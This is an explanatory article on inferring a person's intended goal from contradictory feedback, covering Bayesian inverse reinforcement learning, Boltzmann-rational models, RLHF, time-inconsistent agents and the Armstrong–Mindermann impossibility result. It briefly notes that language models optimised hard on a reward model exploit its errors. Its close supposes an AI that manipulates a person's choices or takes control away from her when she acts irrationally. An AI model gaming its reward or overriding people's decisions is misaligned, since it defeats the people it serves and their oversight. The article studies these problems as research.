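# Inferring intended goals from contradictory or incomplete human feedback

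## How a goal is inferred from feedback

Goal inference is the task of working out what a person wants an AI system to achieve, called the intended goal, from the feedback they give it. Feedback includes ratings, comparisons between two outputs, demonstrations, corrections and instructions. It is often poor evidence of the intended goal because people contradict themselves, leave things out and change their minds.

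A manager asks an AI assistant for a short summary of a meeting. The assistant writes a full page, and she gives it five stars. An hour later, just before sending it round, she deletes most of the page and adds two paragraphs about a budget decision. Her request suggests that she wants brevity, her rating suggests that she liked the page as it stood, and her edit fits neither. Perhaps she wants people who missed the meeting to learn from the summary what they now have to do. Perhaps she rated the page before reading to the end. The assistant cannot tell without some theory of how her goal led to her request, rating and edit.

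She could try to write the goal down exactly, but this is hard. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would have to put numbers on the trade-offs between keeping distance from other cars, obeying the speed limit and reaching the destination. Almost nobody can supply those numbers, even people who can drive. Household robots raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *Distill* (2026), a study of how people instruct robots, counts a statement of intent as adequate only if it contains everything necessary and nothing more. The manager's "short summary" doesn't meet this standard because it leaves out necessary information.

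### Rewards, policies and regret

Researchers represent a goal with a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number, higher for better. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses r(x, y) for the worth of response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) for the probability that the system gives that response. When a task has many steps, the agent adds up the rewards, usually shrinking later ones by a factor γ per step. The expected total is the value of the policy.

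Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one:

regret(π) = value of the best policy − value of π

Regret is the value of the best possible result minus the value of the result the assistant produced, both measured by the person's true reward function. If the best possible summary is worth 10 to the manager and the assistant's is worth 6, the regret is 4. Regret is a better measure than the error in the inferred reward function, because some errors don't make the result worse for the person.

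### Running the choice backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed this. They started with observed behaviour, assumed it was optimal, and searched for the reward function behind it. In a passage quoted in the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they argued that a reward function is often a much more compact description than a copy of the behaviour. For example, if a driver swerves round a pothole, a copy of the driving contains a swerve at that spot, while a reward for an undamaged car also covers the next pothole.

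Real people do not behave optimally, though, and many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), therefore looked for a probability distribution over reward functions, where earlier methods had looked for a single winner. The procedure begins with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each. A human model then supplies, for every candidate, the probability that a person with that goal would have given the feedback that came in. Multiplying the two and rescaling, so that the results add up to one, gives the updated belief. For a candidate reward function r and a choice c, this is Bayes' rule:

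P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The human model is the P(c | r) term, and nearly everything contentious sits inside it, since behaviour alone, without such a model, cannot fix a goal. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better options are chosen more often:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ that was open to the person. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the mistakes disappear. (For one step of a longer demonstration, the expected total from that step onward takes the place of r.)

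*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann formula from the assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best. The formula is the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions beyond that one, and a wider margin means a lower β. This is a decent reason to start with the model when little is known about the person, but it is not evidence that people actually choose this way.

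With two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose 100 raters compare two summaries and 70 prefer A. With β at 1, the fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The usual 95% interval is wide, from about 0.42 to 1.27. If 700 out of 1,000 raters preferred A, the estimate would stay at 0.85 and the interval would narrow to about 0.71 to 0.98. If all 100 preferred A, there would be no finite estimate, because a larger gap would always fit the data slightly better.

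Oddly, the size of the gap between two options comes entirely from the raters who disagree. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that unlimited comparisons with Boltzmann noise reveal how much better one option is than another, while error-free comparisons reveal only their order. A noisy rater is therefore more informative than an error-free one, but, as they stress, only if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

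The formula doesn't determine the rewards uniquely. Only the product of β and the gap appears in it, so the same 70 votes give a gap of 0.42 if β is 2. Adding 10 to the reward of both summaries also changes no prediction, because only the difference counts. This second ambiguity is harmless, since the better summary stays better. Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless for a given purpose when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose. Another harmless ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any table of numbers for the states. What the agent gains on entering a state it loses on leaving, so over a long run the terms cancel and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence.

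Adding a constant to the reward can change which behavior is best when a task can end early. An extra point for every finished summary doesn't change which summary is best, but an extra point for every minute at work rewards a robot for working slowly. Whether an ambiguity in the reward is harmless also depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that if rewards may depend on the state in which a move ends, a reward function can fit perfectly in one environment but be almost unconstrained in another with different dynamics.

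### Choices without a visible menu

Unlike a comparison, most feedback does not come with a stated set of options. When someone grabs a robot's arm or reaches for the off-switch, for example, the alternatives are unclear. Jeon and colleagues address this with a general method called reward-rational choice. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which may be implicit, and translate every option into something the robot could do. The Boltzmann formula then applies to all these kinds of feedback.

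| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each option means as behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two behaviours on offer | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Any course of action open to the person | The course of action itself |
| Physical correction | Any push on the robot | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
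| Instruction | Any instruction that makes sense in the setting | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Reward or punishment | Approval or disapproval | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

If a robot is rolling towards a vase and its owner presses the off-switch, she has in effect preferred "roll this far and then stand still" to "roll all the way", which is what the robot would have done if she had not intervened. The learner can then lower the probability of every goal under which the rest of the path looked good, and this update also applies to other rooms and other vases.

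This method helps most with instructions. A robot that never moves complies perfectly with "Do not go into the water", but an owner who wanted it to stay put could have used a better sentence, and the formula includes that sentence in its denominator. This makes her actual words improbable under the goal "stay put", so the learner gives more weight to goals that involve going somewhere by a dry route.

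The inference depends on a guess about which options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this guess can be wrong when the options are unseen. If the manager edits on a phone where deleting text is a nuisance, a sentence she left in is weak evidence that she wanted it. Milli also treats the type of feedback as a choice. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have nudged it probably thought it was about to do something bad.

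Recent papers still use this approach. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to comparisons and corrections, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models both corrections and switching the agent off as Bradley-Terry choices between two options.

### Two signals that disagree

Because every kind of feedback now takes the same form, a learner can combine different signals by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that the signals are independent given the goal. Jeon and colleagues give each signal its own β.

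Suppose a delivery robot's owner wants either speed or care, and the learner starts with even odds. Under each goal, the matching route is worth one unit more than the other. The owner first compares the two routes, with β = 1, and picks the fast one. Later she corrects the robot by hand, with β = 2, towards the careful route.

- The comparison is e¹ times as probable under speed as under care (73% against 27%).
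- The correction is e² times as probable under care as under speed (88% against 12%).
- The odds for care are therefore e² to e¹, which is e to 1, or 73%.

So the learner leans towards care only because it treats corrections as more reliable. With equal coefficients, the odds would be even. With β = 5 for the correction, the same two pieces of feedback would give odds of e⁴ to 1 for care, a probability of about 98%.

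Bayes' rule divides the probability among the listed goals even when the signals contradict each other, and "fast on empty pavements, careful near people" was not on the list. The problem can still show up as a low probability for the signals themselves. If the goal is care, the probability of this pair is 0.27 × 0.88, or about 24%, slightly below the 25% expected from an owner who flipped a coin each time. One such pair means nothing, but a long run of them would suggest that the list of goals or the human model is wrong.

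### What happens when β is wrong

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues measured how much the coefficient β matters. They simulated a person who wanted a robot to cross a grid of coloured cells, with a reward function that set the value of each colour. They used 1,000 candidate reward functions, few enough to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The person gave five demonstrations, five comparisons or five emergency stops. One learner assumed β = 1 throughout. Another estimated β separately for each type of feedback in a calibration round, where the person pursued four goals that the learner already knew. A third learner was given the true value of β.

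When the feedback was noisy, the fitted β came close to the true value and led to much lower regret than the default. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low, because a single mistake by the person can nearly rule out the true goal when β is high. If the person picks an option one unit worse than the best, the probability of that choice under the true goal is at most e^(−β), which is 37% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. A β that is too low only makes the learner's conclusions more tentative, and more feedback can make up for that.

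Some human mistakes are systematic, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated biased people. One discounted the future too steeply, one fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, and one was an optimist who overrated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β lowered regret for the first two but not for the optimist. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied a lot between reward functions, so a calibrated value did not carry over to other reward functions. At some strengths of optimism, no combination of reward function and β reproduced the behaviour well. Even where fitting β helped, a learner that knew the exact bias often did far better.

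They then tested fitting β with seven users, who gave demonstrations through deliberately difficult controls and comparisons through an easy interface. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues had found that it was better to ask for demonstrations early on and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the order depends on β, with comparisons more informative when people are error-prone and demonstrations more informative when they are reliable. Guessing β too low can therefore still hurt learning. In a simulation where comparisons were highly reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations were nearly random (β = 0.1), the default of 1 led the learner to request the wrong kind of feedback.

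An experiment with seven people in a grid world is weak evidence for the size of these effects, though the arithmetic supports their direction. Calibration is a bigger obstacle. To calibrate, Ghosal and colleagues had to give people a known goal and trust them to pursue it, which is feasible with coloured squares but much less feasible with the manager and her summaries.

### The same model inside language models

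Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this inference to language models at scale. In the standard pipeline, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output, by maximising the Bradley-Terry probability of the raters' choices. Finally, they train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, because a model optimised strongly for that score will exploit the reward model's errors. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. The basic pipeline also assumes that all raters share one underlying reward function.

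Most of this work holds β constant. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested the effect of this when raters err in the same direction. They took questions that trigger known reasoning biases, paired a correct answer with a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The original language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After training with a fixed β, it did so about 1.7% of the time, whatever the value. Lowering β changes the estimated size of a reward gap but cannot change its sign, so training favoured the majority's biased answer at every value.

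They then had another language model estimate how likely each preferred answer was to reflect a bias, and lowered β only for the suspicious comparisons. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. The improvement came from the judge, not the raters, because accuracy rose by at most a percentage point for the types of bias that the judge could barely detect. Horter and colleagues also assume that a true preference lies underneath the biased one. That assumption is easier to accept for their questions, which had correct answers, than for a meeting summary.

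### Four ways to get 70 out of 100

In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 raters preferred summary A. At least four quite different situations produce that split, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 0.85 in all of them.

The raters may share a goal and make random errors, such as misreading or clicking the wrong button, that have no common direction. The model describes this situation, in which more raters give a better estimate of the goal.

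The error may instead be systematic. Suppose summary B is better, but most raters prefer A because it is longer and looks more thorough. Adding ten thousand more such raters would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Correcting the error requires a more accurate model of how people give feedback, or an outside check such as Horter and colleagues' judge.

Missing information can produce the same numbers even if no rater makes a mistake. Seventy raters may have pictured a reader who missed the meeting and thirty a reader who was there, while the data include only their votes. Alternatively, A may contain an invented figure that no rater could check. In both cases the raters chose sensibly given what they knew, so adjusting β does not help. Someone has to record which reader each rater pictured in the first case, and show the raters the source in the second.

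Finally, the raters may have no stable preference. In that case, many would switch sides if asked again a week later, with no new fact or change of purpose to explain it, and further thought would not settle their answers. It is easy to conclude this too soon, because a person who is still learning what works will also switch sides. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling fallible people assume a policy that stays fixed over time. But if no such explanation applies, the formula has no r for β to multiply, and the fitted gap of 0.85 describes only one week's votes.

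## A person who sets out for the café and stops at the donut shop

Some people who change course halfway do have a stable goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models two such people looking for lunch on a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store.

Alice takes the shortest path towards the café, but it passes a donut store, and she goes in and eats. If she wanted donuts all along, she walked too far, because the store's other branch was closer to her starting point, and if she wanted the café, she stopped too early. The Boltzmann-rational model can explain her walk only as random error. Beth starts from the same place and reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut store, and the model can explain her detour only as an error as well.

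### Why the plan fails at the door

Evans and colleagues explain both walks with hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience from psychology. A reward that is d steps away counts for only a fraction of its full value:

discount = 1 / (1 + kd)

The constant k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and time in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are a month further away, $100 after 30 days is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and $110 after 31 days is worth 110/32, or 3.44, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. Her preference switches nine days before the first payment, when both are worth exactly 10. On day 30 the values are 100 and 55 again, and she takes the smaller sum. Under the exponential discounting of ordinary reinforcement learning, each extra day multiplies a reward's value by the same γ, so her preference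 a month ahead would be the same as on the day.

Alice's choice of lunch works the same way. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one value on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterward. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a donut is worth 10 and then −5, while the café is worth 10 and then 10 again. The donut store on Alice's path is six steps from the start. The café is eight steps away by the short route and ten by the long one, and k is 1.

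| Where she stands | Donut store on the path | Café, short route | Café, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 2.11 | 1.74 |
| At the donut store's door | 7.50 | 5.83 | no longer an option |

Alice and Beth share all these numbers and differ only in how they predict their own later choices. Alice, a naive agent, assumes that at the door she will still compare 0.80 with 2.11, so she expects to walk on. Beth, a sophisticated agent, knows that at the door she will be comparing 7.50 with 5.83, so she expects to stop for a donut if she takes the short route. That makes the short route worth 0.80 to her, and the long route is better. If someone closed the long route, Beth would go straight to the nearer donut store, since she would end up with a donut anyway.

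In the formal model the value of action a in state s, seen from a delay of d, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the undiscounted value and a′ is the action the agent expects to take in the next state, s′. A naive agent works out a′ using the delay d + 1. A sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, which is correct because s′ will be the present when she acts in it. Both choose by the Boltzmann formula, so they also make some random mistakes.

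### Inferring the goal and the weakness together

An observer sees only the path, so Evans and colleagues infer five things at once: how much the agent values each restaurant, what it believes is open, the constant k, the amount of random noise, and the agent's type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). They start with uniform priors over limited ranges and apply Bayes' rule to every combination on a grid of values.

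Under the model, Alice's path implies that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, the path puts a lower and an upper bound on the café's value. In the example above, let the café be worth x on arrival and x again a step later, and put the nearer donut store five steps from the start. She set out for the café instead of that store, so x must be above about 4.5. She gave in at the door of the other donut store, so x must be below about 12.9.

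Beth's path is harder to interpret. Her long route also leads past the noodle shop, and if the shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The model can't determine whether she did, but it can infer how the possibilities depend on each other. Beth probably likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but her path is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed. The café's value and k similarly constrain each other, because if the café were good enough or k low enough, she could have trusted herself to walk past the donuts.

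This matters most when the option someone chooses most often is not the one she values most. Evans and colleagues gave the model three lunches by the same agent, two at the donut store and one at the café, reached by Beth's detour. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and explained the café visit as noise, so its predictions about future lunches were vague. The detour is the key evidence, since someone who prefers donuts has little reason to go out of her way to avoid them. Still, 0.59 means odds of only about 7 to 5, and it depends on the priors, rising as Evans and colleagues assumed less noise beforehand.

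Calling the café her goal also means treating the undiscounted values as what she really wants, and we can't justify that step from any path we observe. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, but once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person joins and then goes home, a sophisticated person never joins, and a "resolute" person, who sticks to her original plan, joins and exercises. Each acts optimally under some reasonable definition, and the definitions coincide when discounting is exponential.

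Skalse and Abate also prove that more data would not remove the problem. In nearly every environment they consider, unlimited observations of a hyperbolic discounter fit several reward functions that imply different best actions for her if she stopped discounting. Evans and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity by assuming in advance that the value lies in the restaurants, on arrival and one step later.

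### What human judges can confirm

Alice is fictional, so Evans and colleagues could not ask her what she wanted. Instead, they compared the model's inferences with those of people who saw the same diagrams. In their first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier lunches that suggested a liking for the café, then rated four explanations of either Alice's walk or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. They gave lower ratings to a wish for variety and a fondness for long walks.

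Another 71 people explained one of the walks in their own words, without seeing any earlier lunches. Their top three explanations matched the model's, but temptation now ranked below simpler ones, such as Alice not knowing that the nearer donut store was open. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it produces her path only within a narrow range of values, like the 4.5 to 12.9 above.

Finally, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this share with the model's probability of 0.59, but the two figures measure different things. If all 50 people had thought there was a 59% chance that the person preferred the café, all 50 would have answered "café". The margin of error was 7 percentage points either way, so the result is also compatible with an even split.

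The experiments support a modest claim, that people explain behaviour by temptation and false beliefs and don't simply count choices. They don't show whether those explanations are correct. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to infer people's preferences from their choices. Its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. Its predictions of which of two gambles people would take correlated at 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble with the higher average payout", while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. The language model and the judges both treated other people as more rational than they are. A method can therefore agree with human judges because it makes the same mistake, and Evans and colleagues themselves called for a different standard.

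### Biases that nobody listed

The model can infer from Alice's walk that she was tempted only because Evans and colleagues included temptation among the possible biases. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans work out what happens when the bias is left out. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. One observer assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, this observer is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper, since an optimal person who cared would have started on day one. When she writes it, the observer attributes the whole episode to noise, and the estimate of how much she cares jumps back to roughly where it began. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

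Other omissions are harder to foresee. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting passwords. A learner with no model of forgetting might infer that this person wants to reset passwords all the time. A researcher who notices the error can add forgetfulness to the list, but she may not notice, because a model with the wrong goal can still predict behaviour well. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that they enjoy boring work correctly predicts what they do on 99 of the 100 days. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns that choosing the wrong bias can lead to arbitrarily bad results, and considers learning the biases from data instead.

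Researchers still list by hand the ways a decision-maker might depart from optimal planning. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) infers what language models value when they play games about shared resources. Its method allows for discounting, looking only one step ahead, imprecise choice, repeating the last move, and occasional moves unrelated to any goal. The method predicted new choices better when it estimated these departures along with the values than when it assumed optimal planning.

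Abels and colleagues had told each language model what to care about, using 24 different profiles, so they also had a check that Evans and colleagues lacked. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions. Where they diverged, it is hard to tell whether the inference went wrong or the language model didn't follow its instructions.

### A newcomer who hasn't tried the café

Early choices can also conflict with later ones because the person is still finding out what she likes. Suppose a newcomer to the town eats donuts for a week, tries the café on a whim, and goes there from then on. She ate the donuts because she didn't know about the café, not because she gave in to temptation.

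*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* treats this as a prediction problem. A learner repeatedly picks an action and experiences its reward. A predictor sees her actions but not her rewards, and must keep estimating the reward function as she acts.

Some earlier work assumed a particular way of learning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), an observer sees the learner's successive policies and looks for the reward function that explains each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the learner improves by stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The 2026 paper leaves the method of learning open and assumes only that the learner gets better, in one of two senses:

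- **No-regret learner:** her total regret over T steps grows more slowly than T, so her average regret per step falls to zero.
- **Boltzmann learner:** she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with a fixed β, from her current estimate of the rewards. The errors in that estimate, added up over T steps, grow more slowly than T.

For a no-regret learner, the predictor can find the best action by assuming it is the last one she took. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her regret is at most f(T), a predictor that follows this guess loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. With several states, the predictor copies her last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

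No method can guarantee more than that from such a learner. If the newcomer goes to the café every day, she may love it, or she may not care where she eats. She has no regret in either case, so the predictor's error about the rewards may never shrink, even with unlimited observations. If it doesn't, the predictor will be unreliable about where she goes when the café is closed.

A Boltzmann learner's choices reveal more, because how often she picks the worse option depends on the gap in value, as it did with the 100 raters. With two options, the predictor can estimate that gap by counting her choices and dividing the logarithm of the odds that she picks the better one by β.

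Suppose the café is worth 1 more than the donut store and β is 1, so a person who knows her own tastes picks the café 73% of the time. The newcomer picks at random for 20 lunches and then picks the café 73% of the time. If her choices match these probabilities exactly, the estimated gap in value is 0.78 after 100 lunches and 0.98 after 1,000.

If the person's policy is fixed, the only error in this estimate comes from having seen a limited number of choices. If she is still learning what she likes, her own error about her preferences adds to it. When that error, summed over time, grows no faster than √T, the predictor's total error also grows roughly as √T, and its average error falls to zero about as fast as it would with a fixed policy. If she learns more slowly, her own error dominates the bound.

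The guarantee holds only if the predictor knows β, the rewards add up to a known constant, and the learner has tried every option at least once. The bound is loose when she picks some options very rarely. A similar √T guarantee for predicting her eventual choice probabilities is still a conjecture.

The counting method ignores the order of her choices. It treats them as if they came from a fixed policy, so it relies on the early mistakes becoming a small share of the total, which can take a long time. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a learner on a small grid, with 25 candidate reward functions that each had a prior probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, a Bayesian observer that assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. It did worst on the earliest attempts and improved as the learner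 settled down. An observer that accounted for learning did much better, even when its model of the learning was wrong in the details. For one type of learner, it gave the true reward function at least 20% in most of the settings that Giles and Chan tried.

They also found that a learner can be more informative than an expert. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each delivers an apple half the time and a banana half the time. An expert who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choice reveals nothing about which fruit she likes. But if a beginner gets an apple and presses the same button again, she probably likes apples.

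Both senses of getting better rule out a person who stops learning too early. One bad salad might put the newcomer off the café for good, and an observer who only watches would never find out that she was wrong. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that can intervene by deciding what the person gets after she makes a request. Always providing what she has requested most often works if she knows her tastes and occasionally slips. But if she is still learning and always requests what has seemed best so far, she and the robot can get stuck on the worse option forever.

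The robot can avoid this by sometimes providing something else, less and less often but never stopping. As long as she most often requests the option with the best average so far, the share of bad choices falls to zero. Chan and colleagues also found that a worse learner can be easier to help. Someone who repeats her last choice after a good meal and switches after a bad one will keep going back to bad restaurants on her own. But the robot can infer from each of her requests whether the last meal was good, so it can choose as well as if it had observed the quality of each meal directly.

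## One behaviour that fits opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't infer the human model and the goal together from behaviour alone. Being able to do so would help, because nobody can list every human bias in advance.

They describe a person as two parts. The reward function R is what she wants. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and it holds everything else about how she decides, including her biases and false beliefs. Her policy π is what her planner makes of her reward function:

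π = p(R)

An observer sees π and has to recover the pair (p, R).

Suppose a poker player faces the last bet of the evening and knows whether she holds the winning hand. She calls (matches the bet) when she is winning and folds when she is losing. Let R stand for money, so that in each situation the action that leaves her richer gets +1 and the other gets −1. At least three pairs produce this play:

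| Goal | Planner | With a winning hand | With a losing hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: she wants money | Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | Calls | Folds |
| −R: she wants to lose money | Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | Calls | Folds |
| 0: she wants nothing | Fixed: gives these two actions for any goal | Calls | Folds |

Watching her at other tables doesn't help, because a player who wants to lose but always picks the wrong action for that goal will call with every winning hand there too. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows her whole policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, using a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy. Her play is therefore also compatible with a goal that has nothing to do with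 poker.

In Bayesian terms, the probability of her behaviour given a goal is an average over all the planners she might have. Without a prior over planners, that average is undefined, and her behaviour alone cannot supply that prior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### How bad the wrong goal can be

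Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change what the person would want done, but replacing R with −R reverses it. Suppose an assistant takes over one bet for a player who has a winning hand, without knowing whether her goal is R or −R. If it calls, its regret is 0 under R and 2 under −R. If it folds, its regret is 2 under R and 0 under −R. If it tosses a fair coin to decide, its expected regret is 1 under either goal.

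The same thing happens in any environment. For every policy, the regret under R and the regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and the worst achievable value, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. This gives the bound that Armstrong and Mindermann take over from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals:

max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R)

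Whatever the assistant does, there is a goal for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. An assistant that guesses R may do very well, but behaviour alone can't rule out this worst case.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

The obvious objection is that the theory that the player is anti-rational and wants to lose is silly, and that a learner should prefer simple theories. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper addresses this objection. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

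Their argument starts from the fact that any pair that fits already contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the shortest such pair takes a million bits. Adding ten bits of instructions to run the planner on the reward function gives a program for the policy. Another ten bits wrap that policy in a planner that ignores its input, and add a reward of zero everywhere. The resulting pair has no goal and is at most 20 bits longer than the simplest pair.

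Two other degenerate pairs have equally short descriptions. One combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does. The other negates both the planner and the reward. Negating both parts of the pair that most people would consider correct also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so "wants money, rational" and "wants to lose, anti-rational" fit the same behaviour and have descriptions of nearly the same length.

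Armstrong and Mindermann prove all of this up to a constant of c bits (20 in the example), and count pairs within c bits of each other as comparably simple. But a common simplicity prior halves a candidate's probability with every extra bit, so a candidate 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times more probable. The proved part therefore doesn't rule out using such a prior to find the sensible pair, if that pair happens to be the shortest.

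They argue that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, which removes most of that hope. They can't prove this because they have no formal definition of a sensible pair, and anyone who had one would already have solved the problem. They offer three reasons instead.

- **Biases carry a lot of detail.** In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects this particular person.
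- **The policy doesn't determine the split.** Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A particular split therefore contains information about whoever made it.
- **Nobody has found a simple rule.** Philosophers and economists have looked for a long time. Armstrong and Mindermann call this failure indicative but not a proof.

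The point about the split matters most, because the details of the biases are already in the policy, which the degenerate pairs also contain. The sensible pair loses if it needs more than c bits of extra information. Twenty bits is less than three characters of text, while a single paragraph of instructions for telling mistakes from wishes would take thousands of bits. The claim could still fail if the shortest program for a person's behaviour were organised as a goal and a planner, because the split would then require no extra information. That seems unlikely for a brain, though nobody has shown it to be false.

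### Choosing the language, and other escapes

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes a very long program, so that choosing the simplest pair would give the right answer. But the designer would need to know the sensible pair already, so the assumption would be built into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the basic steps of their constructions, such as flipping a sign or picking the largest of several numbers, take at most c bits. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

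They also tried other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time leaves the pair with no goal as simple as before, since that pair takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting only the complexity of the goal favours a goal that gives every outcome zero reward, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Someone could require the goal and the planner to be about equally complex, but a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another elsewhere would probably meet that requirement.

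People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to them as well, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, such as the belief that people who win at poker usually meant to win. Such assumptions can be wrong even when everyone shares them. The human judges, for example, overestimated how rational other people are.

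Evidence might also come from looking inside the person. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two programs for a player whose opponent is acting as if he had unbeatable cards. One program works out the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other judges the chance from the opponent's confidence and calls if it is below 50%, because this player wants to flatter the opponent by letting him win. Both call on this hand. Anyone who reads the code can tell which player wants money if the variables mean what their names suggest, but the variables in a brain have no names.

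The same ambiguity makes manipulation hard to define. If an app changes what someone buys, her purchases fit both a rational person with a new goal and a person with her old goal whose planner the app has overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest calling an AI's action an override when it puts the person in a situation where her behaviour has high regret under her reward function. But by this definition, failing to make her perfectly rational is also an override, and an AI that served her goal as well as possible would take control away from her whenever she was irrational.

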